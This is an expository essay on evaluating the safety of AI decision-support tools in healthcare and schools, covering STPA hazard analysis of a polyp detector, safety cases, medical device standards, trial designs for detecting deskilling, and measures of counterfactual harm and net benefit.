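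In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, recount that the car's software misclassified her and her path. Investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. A company can foresee that people will stop paying attention to a car that usually drives itself well.

In ISO 21448's terms, the hospital model that predicted cost had an inadequate specification, and the sepsis model's false alarms are a performance limitation. If a radiologist looks less closely where the AI has marked nothing, that would count as foreseeable misuse, although "misuse" is a harsh word for a normal response to a tool that is seldom wrong. The standard applies only to road vehicles, and ISO marked it for revision in October 2025.

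### STPA, worked through on a polyp detector

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), can be used for any system. Like a fault tree, it produces scenarios that could lead to an accident, but *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) explains that these include scenarios in which nothing fails. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. Next they look for control actions that could create a hazard. Finally, they work out why a person or program might take those actions.

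A hospital could do a small version of this analysis before buying polyp-detection software. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Losses here include a bowel cancer that the examination could have prevented, and bleeding or a torn bowel after a doctor removes a harmless growth.

The hospital might then list three hazards, or states of the system that could lead to these losses:

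- **Missed adenoma:** the examination ends with an adenoma still in the bowel and nobody aware of it.
- **Needless removal:** a doctor removes a growth that would never have done harm.
- **Weak unaided detection:** the hospital's doctors find too few adenomas when they work without the software.

A clinician's weak ability to detect growths without the software counts as a hazard, even though it may harm nobody until the software is off or misses a growth. A software crash is one possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on the list of hazards. Analysts who start with causes tend to overlook other causes.

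The control structure has three controllers:

| Controller | What it does | What information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Buys the software, sets its sensitivity, decides when it is on, schedules training | Overall detection rate, complications, complaints |
| Doctor | Moves the camera, removes growths | Video, the software's boxes, laboratory reports on the growths removed |
| Software | Directs the doctor's attention by drawing boxes | Video |

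Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, and if that picture is wrong, an otherwise safe action can be unsafe. For example, a doctor may believe that an area without boxes has no polyps, and nobody will correct that belief because the laboratory reports only on growths the doctor found.

The hospital's understanding can be wrong too. In the earlier example based on the VHA's figures, the detection rate was 50.7 per cent before the software arrived, and is now 54.9 per cent with it and 44.7 per cent without it. If the software is on for 95 per cent of examinations, the overall detection rate is 54.4 per cent. Managers see a gain of nearly 4 points, but they cannot see from the overall rate that unaided detection has fallen by 6. If they had filled in the table's last column, they would have seen that they needed a separate figure for unaided detection.

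*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways a control action can be hazardous. The next table gives an example of each, with the constraint that would prevent it.

| Type | Example for the polyp detector | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary action does not happen | The doctor does not look behind a fold, because no box has appeared | Missed adenoma | The doctor inspects the whole lining, with or without boxes |
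| An unsafe action happens | The doctor removes a harmless growth because the software marked it | Needless removal | The doctor assesses every marked growth before removing it |
| An action comes too early or too late | The box appears after the camera has moved on | Missed adenoma | Boxes appear while the growth is in view, at the speed doctors really work |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The hospital ends practice without the software once it is installed | Weak unaided detection | The unaided detection rate stays above a set minimum |

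None of these examples requires a fault. Software that meets its stated delay could still draw the box late if the company tested it with the camera moving more slowly. In the last step of the analysis, the hospital would ask why doctors move the camera faster than the company expected. If they do so because their schedules are too full, longer appointments may help more than better software.

A hospital that sets a minimum unaided detection rate has to be able to measure whether doctors meet it. A doctor whose true rate is 28 per cent could easily score between 16 and 40 per cent in 50 examinations by chance. With 800 examinations, the range narrows to about 25 to 31 per cent. A minimum of 25 per cent would therefore make sense for a team that pools its results, but not for one doctor over a few months.

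The measurement also puts some patients at risk. If the hospital switches the software off for a tenth of examinations, and the software adds 4.2 percentage points to detection as it did at the VHA, about four in every 1,000 patients will go home with adenomas that the software would have helped to find. Testing doctors on recorded examinations avoids this. But doctors who know they are being tested may search harder than usual, so the test could detect a lost skill and still miss a drop in attention.

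Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when a hazard has occurred. For example, if the team's rate falls below the minimum, the hospital might require a second doctor to watch every examination done without the software until the rate recovers.

Schools could ask the same four questions about their tools. GPT Base often gave Turkish pupils a solution before they had tried the problem themselves. If the loss is that pupils learn less, this is an unsafe action of the "too early" type. A school that monitors messages could list the outing of a pupil as a loss, and then ask who should not see a given alert.

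### What STPA has found so far

Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison STPA had found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. Leveson is more careful in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), where she says that there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the most common method in the chemical industry, and that the published ones have weaknesses. HAZOP teams look for deviations from normal operation, such as a pipe with no flow.

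The best comparison Nancy Leveson knows of concerns a fertilizer plant. An expert HAZOP team analysed part of the plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions, but missed a problem with the cutoff of a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that didn't know about the fire then studied the same design and identified the causes of the fire, with less than half as many people and in less than half the time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single plant, and Leveson invented STPA.

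In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and an older method to MammoBot, a prototype robot with two arms that hold a woman in position for a mammogram if she lacks the strength to hold herself. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions, or people misreading what the robot was doing. The team turned these hazards into new safety requirements but has not yet shown that the requirements protect patients. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) offers a guideline for applying STPA to AI in general, adapted to systems whose workings are opaque and whose abilities are uncertain.

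STPA lists things that could happen but does not estimate how often they do. The analysis of the polyp detector gives a hospital a reason to measure unaided detection, but it cannot show whether the decline in Poland was real.

### Which harms belong in a safety analysis

Analysts who begin with losses have to decide which ones count. Habli and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, describe six scenarios:

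- A self-driving car misreads stop signs and crashes.
- A health screening system does as well as existing services overall, but worse for patients with dark skin.
- A tool that advises doctors weakens trust in human clinical judgement.
- A generative AI system spreads fake news that erodes confidence in independent regulators.
- A sentencing system makes racially biased recommendations.
- AI-generated content on social media undermines confidence in an election result.

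They then set out five options for the scope of AI safety.

| Option | Harms included | Scenarios covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Broad | All ethical, legal, social, political and economic harms | All six |
| 2. Traditional | Physical and psychological harm to people, damage to property and the environment | Car |
| 3. Refined | As in option 2, plus wider harms such as discrimination if they end in one of those | Car, screening |
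| 4. Direct causes | As in option 3, plus wider harms that directly cause one of those | Car, screening, clinical advice |
| 5. Comprehensive | As in option 4, plus wider harms that contribute indirectly | Car, screening, clinical advice, fake news, and perhaps the other two |

Habli and McDermid consider the traditional scope too narrow and fear that the broad one would overwhelm existing methods. They favour option 5, which keeps physical, psychological and environmental harm at the centre and treats other wrongs as possible causes of it. For example, an analyst would examine a fall in public trust if it might lead people to refuse a vaccine, but not for its own sake.

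In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), including Habli and McDermid, use the type of harm to decide what safety engineering should cover. They want safety engineers to treat psychological harm as seriously as physical harm, whereas in the past engineers mostly considered it when it could lead to an accident, as with an overloaded pilot. They would leave systemic harm, meaning broad damage to communities, institutions or society, to the wider field of AI ethics.

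Fearnley and colleagues base their case for including psychological harm partly on social media. Concern about its effects on users' mental health led to new laws, including the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological". Psychologists also have established ways to measure distress, so engineers could include it in existing risk assessments. Fearnley and colleagues count even temporary frustration as harm, but an annoying product is not necessarily unsafe, because a system is unsafe only if the risk of harm is unacceptable.

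They exclude systemic harm for two reasons. It builds up slowly and depends on politics, culture and the economy, so an engineer can hardly estimate how likely it is or test for it before release. And the word "safety" loses its meaning if it covers every bad outcome. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that an international declaration on AI safety had stretched the concept to "pretty much all values under the sun".

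The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants a wider definition of AI safety that reflects the variety of harms from AI. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in Science that making advanced AI safe also means protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it listed systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety.

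The cost algorithm supports their side. Reviewing patients one at a time would have shown only that some got a place on the programme and others did not. Obermeyer and colleagues found the harm by comparing Black and White patients with the same score. STPA can accommodate such a comparison, since analysts may choose any loss, and *E-LENS* (2025) gives loss of fairness as an example.

Fearnley and colleagues' practical objection is convincing for harms such as the erosion of democracy, which no hospital could measure or prevent, but much weaker for unequal treatment that appears in a hospital's own records. A better test might be whether the organisation using the tool can detect the harm and act on it.

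Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. That definition would also miss the harm to the Turkish pupils who learned less with GPT Base, because they did not think they had learned less. Fearnley and colleagues may intend to cover such cases, since their paper mentions "cognitive atrophy" as a harm to study.

### Arguing that a tool is safe in use

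Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal, and the company, which knows the system best, has to argue with evidence that the system meets that goal. This suits fast-changing technology, since detailed rules can be out of date by the time they take effect.

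A developer could write a safety case for an AI model that covers nothing except accuracy. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure that makes this difficult. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the argument has three levels:

1. **Ethics.** The benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected.
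2. **The system.** The tool, together with the people and equipment around it, is sufficiently safe throughout its working life, both within the conditions it was designed for and outside them.
3. **The model.** The AI model meets the safety requirements that follow from the hazards at the system level.

Accuracy figures are evidence for the third level only. They matter to safety if somebody has shown which errors are dangerous in that setting and how rare those errors need to be.

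Habli and colleagues illustrate the link with a model that recommends sepsis treatment, including doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Doctors had made large changes between consecutive doses in 3 per cent of cases, but the model recommended them in 35 per cent. The researchers altered the model's training to penalise such changes, which cut the figure to 8 per cent. A general measure of performance might never have revealed the problem. The model's dose changes are now closer to those of doctors, but the result does not show that patients would do better.

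The ethical level draws on *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022), under which a system is acceptable only if nobody affected could reasonably object to its use. Developers must show, among other things, that no group bears risks without receiving benefits. Women overdiagnosed through AI-supported screening are a hard case for this standard because they bear the harm while other women gain from earlier treatment, and nobody can identify either group beforehand. A screening programme could reply that every woman accepts a small risk in return for a larger chance of benefit, but only if the women know about both.

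### The rules for medical devices and English hospitals

Medical device companies already have to manage risk, and most follow the international standard ISO 14971. A company identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the harm each could cause, reduces the risks, and decides whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. It also has to collect information after the product goes on sale. The standard requires companies to consider hazards "in both normal and fault conditions", along with foreseeable misuse, so it covers harm from a device that works correctly.

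It also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. A safer design comes first, then protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and finally warnings and training. A company that responds to automation bias by adding a paragraph to the manual is using the weakest option. Hiding the software's marks until the radiologist has finished reading, as in the MASAI trial, is a design change.

ISO 14971 leaves each company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it does not apply to doctors' decisions about using a device in a particular procedure. Yet many harms from accurate tools depend on those decisions, and on staffing and training that the company does not control.

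England's health service deals with part of this problem through two standards. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them. Both count psychological trauma as harm, and both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case, and a clinical safety officer, who must be a suitably trained senior clinician. A hospital therefore has to consider how the software will work with its own staff, patients and procedures, and cannot simply file the company's safety case.

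### A safety case for the polyp detector

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". A hospital's top-level claim should likewise be about use. For the polyp detector, it might be "Colonoscopy with this software is acceptably safe for our patients, and remains so when the software is unavailable." The hospital would have to support several narrower claims.

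| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The software is as accurate here as the company states | A test on the hospital's own recorded examinations, including flat growths and sessile serrated lesions |
| Doctors find more dangerous growths with it | A comparison of examinations with and without the software, counting advanced adenomas separately |
| Doctors can still work without it | The team's unaided detection rate, measured regularly against the minimum |
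| The additional removals are worth their risks | Laboratory results and complications for the growths removed |
| No group of patients is worse off | Detection and complication rates by age, sex and ethnicity |
| The hospital will notice if any of this changes | A named person who reviews the figures, and agreed levels at which the hospital will act |

Only the first claim is about accuracy. A company could supply much of the evidence for it, but evidence for the others would come mostly from trials and from monitoring at the hospital.

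An honest safety case for the software would currently have gaps. Good trials show that the software raises adenoma detection but have not shown that it prevents cancer, and studies of deskilling have had conflicting results. Habli argues that a safety case should state such uncertainties openly, so that others can judge whether the argument still holds. A hospital might reasonably decide to use the software anyway, provided it states what it does not know and which results would make it stop using the software.

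### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Critics object that companies can produce a long safety case without making anything safer. The standard example is a British Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case but caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. According to Leveson, the official review found that those responsible for the safety case had concentrated on showing that the Nimrod was safe instead of looking for what might make it dangerous.

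Leveson thinks this is typical. By the time a company assesses a finished system, changing it is so expensive that nobody wants to find a serious problem. Hospitals face a similar pressure once they have signed a contract and trained their staff. She recommends analysing hazards before the design is fixed, which for a hospital means before it buys the software.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge the danger and concede that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries adopted them because they seemed sensible. Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case should be a way of thinking about safety, with the document as its record, and that it should change as new evidence arrives. That describes a good safety case, but it does not prevent people from writing bad ones. There are still few published examples from real AI systems, and the paper calls for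 more.

One protection is to write claims that can turn out to be false. "Staff have received training on automation bias" will be true whatever happens to patients. "In the last 800 examinations without the software, our doctors found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients" may be false next year, and then the hospital has to act. It also helps to have somebody outside the project look for evidence against each claim. Aviation follows a similar principle by requiring more independent checks for more critical systems. A small hospital may not be able to afford an independent review of every product, but hospitals that use the same software could share the cost and compare their figures.

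## Measuring whether people are better off

An accuracy test compares a tool's answers with the correct ones. To find harm from an accurate tool, researchers have to compare people who had the tool with similar people who did not, and the result depends heavily on which outcomes they measure.

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a program called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads clinicians' notes during visits and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared care with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. According to OpenAI, which took part in the study, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians who read the notes. But when the clinics phoned patients afterwards, the two groups reported similar results.

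*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 of the clinics. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, and reviewers more often found their treatment plans appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool, compared with 2.0 per cent of the other patients. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Any effect on patients' recovery was therefore probably small.

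### Randomising clinicians or schools

The Kenyan trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. Randomising individual patients would have given more precise results, but a clinician who learns something from the AI with one patient may then use it with a patient in the control group. Teachers might likewise use what they learn with one pupil to help another, so education researchers often randomise classes or schools.

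Randomising 103 clinicians rather than thousands of patients makes chance imbalances between the groups more likely. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the comparison group. Such imbalances probably explain why treatment failed slightly more often with the tool before the adjustment and less often after it. Clinicians in the same clinic also talk to one another, so some of the AI's advice may have reached the comparison group, making the tool's effect look smaller. Randomising whole clinics would largely prevent this but leave only 16 to compare.

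Trials can cost far more than the software. AI Consult cost about 4 US cents per patient to run, while research assistants had to screen 17,626 patients for the trial and obtain consent from those who took part. A trial may also make a tool look more effective than it is if staff give it more attention than usual because they know researchers are watching.

A different design compares two decisions about the same patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, tested an AI adviser at two Nigerian clinics. A health worker wrote a care plan, read the AI's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

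The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and said the AI had helped them give better care in 95 per cent of visits. But the physicians preferred the original plan for 14 to 26 per cent of patients, depending on the measure, and the revised plan for only slightly more. Academic doctors who read only the notes viewed the revised plans more favourably. For 59 patients whose plans both groups rated, the academics found fault with the revised plans 16 percentage points less often than with the originals, while the physicians rated the two versions about the same.

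The academics had more training and may have judged long-term risks better, but the physicians had met the patients. Ratings of notes are therefore weak evidence of whether patients are better off. A worker who expects advice may also write a less careful first plan, which is a weakness of the design.

### Staged roll-out

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the tool, in random order, and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison group. This design suits organisations that cannot install a tool everywhere at once. The Veterans Health Administration, for example, randomly chose which hospitals would get polyp-detection software first. However, once every site has the tool, no comparison group remains, so a slow harm such as deskilling may go unnoticed.

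Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a "double wedge" trial design to deal with this. Some clinicians always have the tool, some never do, some get it at different times, and others start with it and lose it at different times. The table gives invented results for the fourth month of such a trial.

| Clinicians in month four | Correct decisions |
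|---|---|
| Have never had the tool | 80% |
| Have it for the first time | 88% |
| Have had it since month one | 84% |
| Have just lost it after three months | 77% |

The tool's immediate effect is a gain of 8 percentage points. Repeated use cuts the gain by 4 points, which Wang and Baiocchi call a habituation effect. Clinicians who lose the tool do 3 points worse than those who never had it, a negative skilling effect, or deskilling. A standard trial would compare only clinicians who always had the tool with those who never did, so it would show a gain of 4 points but would not show the habituation or deskilling.

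Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, and only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. If a tool's benefit fades, it could mean that clinicians have come to trust the tool too much or that they have started to ignore it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Their double wedge trial design also needs many clinicians, because it divides them among so many schedules.

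### Groups kept without the tool

After the roll-out, an organisation can keep a small random group of people whose care is not based on the predictions. Fybish and Susnjak note that developers can also use this group's outcomes to retrain the model on data it has not influenced.

Suppose the hypothetical radiotherapy hospital had kept treating 100 of its 1,000 patients regardless of their forecast. Of the 50 with fast-growing tumours, 20 (40 per cent) would survive six months, compared with 20 per cent of similar patients under the new rule. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the hospital would have good reason to suspect that the rule caused it.

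If the tool helps, patients in a comparison group miss the benefit, so the hospital has to decide how long it can justify withholding the tool from them. Their predictions also have to stay hidden from their doctors, because a doctor cannot easily disregard a forecast of death.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a trial with a related design at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. For 30 months, the trial randomised, case by case, whether the judge saw a risk score for a defendant awaiting trial. Seeing the score made little difference to judges' decisions overall. Wang and Baiocchi warn that randomising case by case gives a biased answer if people's habits change with use. Suppose over-reliance gradually cancels out a tool's benefit. Someone who sees its advice in only half their cases may come to rely on it less than someone who sees it every time,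 so the trial would overstate the benefit of constant use.

### Before-and-after comparisons

The cheapest method is to use existing records to compare results before and after people start using a tool. But anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the tool. The fall in polyp detection in Poland, for example, coincided with a rise in the number of colonoscopies.

The timing of a purchase can also mislead. A hospital that usually has 50 sepsis deaths a year might buy a prediction tool after a year with 60. If deaths then return to 50 by chance, the tool will seem to have saved ten lives. Comparing the hospital with similar ones that did not buy the tool helps, but only if deaths in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

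A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a study that compared decisions before and after the law. Judges became more lenient overall, but White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The law also required judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, or give a reason for not doing so. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the law.

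### Why rare harms need large samples

During the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or went into hospital. Reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. But the trial could easily have missed a small increase in such events.

Suppose a tool raises the rate of a serious harm from 4 to 5 per 1,000 patients. With 4,700 patients in each group, about the size of the Kenyan trial, researchers would expect 19 cases without the tool and 23 or 24 with it. Chance alone often produces a difference of six or seven, so this increase would be hard to detect. With 70,000 in each group, they would expect 280 and 350 cases. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 25, so a gap of 70 would be much easier to distinguish from chance. The usual sample-size formula also gives about 70,000 per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this increase.

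Detecting a rise in harm from 20 to 25 per cent, the same relative increase, takes only about 1,100 people in each group. Researchers need more people when they randomise clinicians, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting modest effects on rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend their trial.

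### Monitoring after deployment

Many harms will therefore become visible only after a tool is widely used, if at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

A hospital that monitors only an AI tool's accuracy can miss harm to patients, since a model's AUC can rise because the model is harming them. The hospital also needs to record what the tool advised, what the doctor did and what happened to the patient. It can then see, for instance, whether doctors follow the same advice less often for one group of patients than for another.

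Outcomes need the same breakdown by group. Suppose 5 per cent of a hospital's 10,000 patients had complications before it introduced a tool. Afterwards, the rate falls to 4.5 per cent among 9,000 of them but rises to 8 per cent among the other 1,000. Total complications fall from 500 to 485, even though the smaller group has 30 more. However, a hospital that checks 20 groups will find about one apparent change by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so it should look for the same pattern in new data before acting.

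Some developers use a second AI model to grade a clinical system's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the grader can change too, for example when its developer updates it. Having the grader re-grade a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled can reveal such a change. Clinicians also have to check new cases, including answers the grader rejected, because patients change and the grading criteria may leave out an important harm.

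A hospital or school should separately test how well people work without the AI tool, first before introducing it and then at fixed intervals, using new cases of similar difficulty each time. Without the first test, nobody can tell whether a later score of 70 per cent is a decline. A comparison group that doesn't use the tool would help to separate deskilling from the effects of other changes, such as staff turnover.

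Targets can distort any of these figures. For example, if managers judge hospitals by how well their patients do, hospitals may avoid the sickest patients.

### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

In ordinary records, people with poor forecasts do worse partly because they were at greater risk to begin with. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that removes this difference. Researchers assign predictions to people at random and compare their outcomes. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the predictions and how people responded to them. Researchers can run the test while collecting data, before building a model.

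The number of people needed for each prediction is roughly

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two outcome rates and d is the difference between them. In the radiotherapy hospital, if doctors treated only patients with good forecasts and the forecasts were random, 50 per cent of patients with good forecasts and 40 per cent of the others would survive. The sum is 0.9 and the difference 0.1, so N is about 190. For survival rates of 40 and 38 per cent, it is about 4,600. With these numbers the average result only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about twice as many people.

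The method assumes that a prediction affects everyone similarly, that outcomes arrive promptly and that the records are correct. If a prediction helped half the patients and hurt the other half equally, the overall rates would match and the test would detect no effect. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one. Even a positive result shows only that predictions affect outcomes, so finding out whether a real tool helps still requires comparing outcomes with and without it.

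Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the method on data from a fashion website that had randomly varied where products appeared on the page. In the men's data, position had a tiny effect on clicks. Even with samples of 100,000, the test detected this effect only about half the time, partly because clicks were rare.

The ethical limits are stricter in medicine. A random forecast of death could lead a doctor to stop useful treatment. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be inappropriate to use a model when a possible effect is too subtle to detect, testing for it would be costly or unethical, and no other method can settle the matter. That seems too strict for a tool whose worst plausible effect is minor.

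### Ten decisions corrected and three spoiled

Suppose doctors working alone make the right decision for 80 of 100 patients. A tool leads them to correct ten wrong decisions but also to change three right ones to wrong ones.

| | Right with the tool | Wrong with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| Wrong without the tool | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

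Suppose doctors use an AI tool in decisions about 100 patients, and it corrects ten decisions they would have got wrong but spoils three they would have got right. If a wrong decision leaves a patient worse off, those three patients have suffered counterfactual harm, because they would have been better off had nobody used the tool. An ordinary trial would show only that doctors were right 80 per cent of the time without the tool and 87 per cent with it. The result would be the same if the tool had corrected seven decisions and spoiled none, or corrected 20 and spoiled 13.

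Staff may notice more easily when an AI tool corrects a decision than when it makes one worse. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician who says she would have missed a heart defect in an infant in Nairobi without AI Consult. A clinician who made a mistake because the tool misled her might never find out.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies tools that narrow the possible answers to a shortlist and require the user to choose from it. A short list makes the right answer easier to pick, but if the list omits that answer, the user cannot choose correctly. The paper counts a case as harm when someone who was right alone would have been wrong with the tool.

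An AI tool that narrows a person's options to a short list can cause harm by leading someone who would have been right alone to choose a wrong answer. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by assuming that removing wrong options never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs only when the person would have been right alone and the list leaves out the right answer. A developer can count such cases from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the tool. Nobody can verify the assumption, because it concerns how the same person would answer the same question with and without the wrong options. Experiments can check a weaker assumption about average success rates, but it gives only a range for how often harm occurs, and the range is often wide.

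The researchers tested the idea on people's attempts to identify objects in distorted photographs. Every setting that shortened the lists of possible answers caused some harm. When the researchers limited harm to 1 per cent of cases, the settings with the highest accuracy exceeded the limit. Longer lists left out the right answer less often but gave less help, so the developer had to trade accuracy against harm. The experiments did not involve medical decisions and treated all mistakes as equally serious.

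People disagree about whether the three spoiled decisions matter separately from the net gain of seven. On one view, only the total counts. A hospital that rejects the tool to protect three patients leaves ten others with wrong decisions. If nobody can tell beforehand who will be in which group, every patient has a better chance of a correct decision with the tool and good reason to choose it.

On the other view, the three have a special complaint because the hospital's choice made them worse off. Straitouri and colleagues appeal to the medical principle of "first, do no harm". People disagree in a similar way about cash bail. Some add up the harm from crime and detention, while others object that bail jails poor people who would have committed no crime if released. The argument from equal chances also fails if the three belong to a recognisable group, such as patients with dark skin, because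 those patients could know in advance that the tool was worse for them.

When mistakes are equally serious and affect people at random, the total is the better guide to whether to use the tool. The right decisions that doctors change to wrong ones after seeing its advice still matter for how to use it. If doctors recorded their own decision before seeing the advice, they might correct nine wrong decisions and change only one right decision to a wrong one. The net gain would rise to eight, and fewer people would be harmed.

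### When some mistakes cost more than others

Subtracting the three decisions the tool spoiled from the ten it corrected gives a net gain of seven, but only if every mistake is equally harmful. If each spoiled decision did four times as much harm as each corrected mistake would have done, the tool would cause more harm than it prevented.

Net benefit is a measure that takes such differences into account for alerts. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, gives the formula

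net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of patients and t the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A doctor who would treat at a 10 per cent risk accepts nine needless treatments for each necessary one, so a false alarm counts a ninth as much as a correct alert.

The updated sepsis model raised 25 correct alerts and 163 false alarms per 1,000 visits at Michigan. If acting is worthwhile once the chance of sepsis reaches 10 per cent, the model's net benefit is 25 − 163/9, or about 7 per 1,000 visits, which is as good as finding seven cases with no false alarms. If the threshold is 15 per cent, the net benefit is about −4, so acting on every alert would be worse than ignoring them all. The net benefit turns negative above a threshold of about 13 per cent, which is the share of alerts that are correct.

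Two models can have the same net benefit and make different mistakes. At a 10 per cent threshold, 30 correct alerts with 90 false alarms score the same as 25 correct alerts with 45 false alarms. The threshold also has to reflect the real harms of treating and not treating. Net benefit is calculated from predictions, so it can't replace a trial that measures what doctors do and how patients fare.

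### The cost of waiting for a trial

Requiring outcome trials can delay tools that would help people. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, but the results didn't come out until summer 2026. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to perform better than the one they tested. If every update needed its own trial, the evidence would always be out of date.

A rough calculation can show whether a trial is worth the delay. Suppose a group of clinics sees 10,000 patients during a 12-week trial and about 43,000 in a year. If the tool corrects ten decisions and spoils three per 100 patients, withholding it from half the patients during the trial results in 350 fewer correct decisions. If it instead corrects three and spoils ten, adopting it without a trial results in about 3,000 fewer correct decisions in the first year, compared with 350 fewer if the clinics run a trial. On these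 figures, a trial is worth running if the chance that the tool is this harmful exceeds about 12 per cent. The calculation assumes that the clinics act on the results at once and would otherwise not notice the harm for a year.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* proposes choosing an evaluation method that the organisation can carry out. An organisation with only overall figures can compare them before and after it introduces the tool. If it can randomise access to the tool, it can get stronger evidence. This approach is practical, but the organisations least able to run a trial may still use high-risk tools.

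The amount of evidence a tool needs should depend on its risk. A program that tidies up notes could be introduced with a before-and-after check and regular monitoring. Software that changes how carefully doctors search for cancer should have a randomised roll-out, which need not take much longer than an ordinary one. A rule that withholds treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly should have a trial before any hospital relies on it. After a minor update, tests on a fixed set of cases and on new ones may be enough, with a new trial only if the tool's advice or the way staff use it changes substantially.
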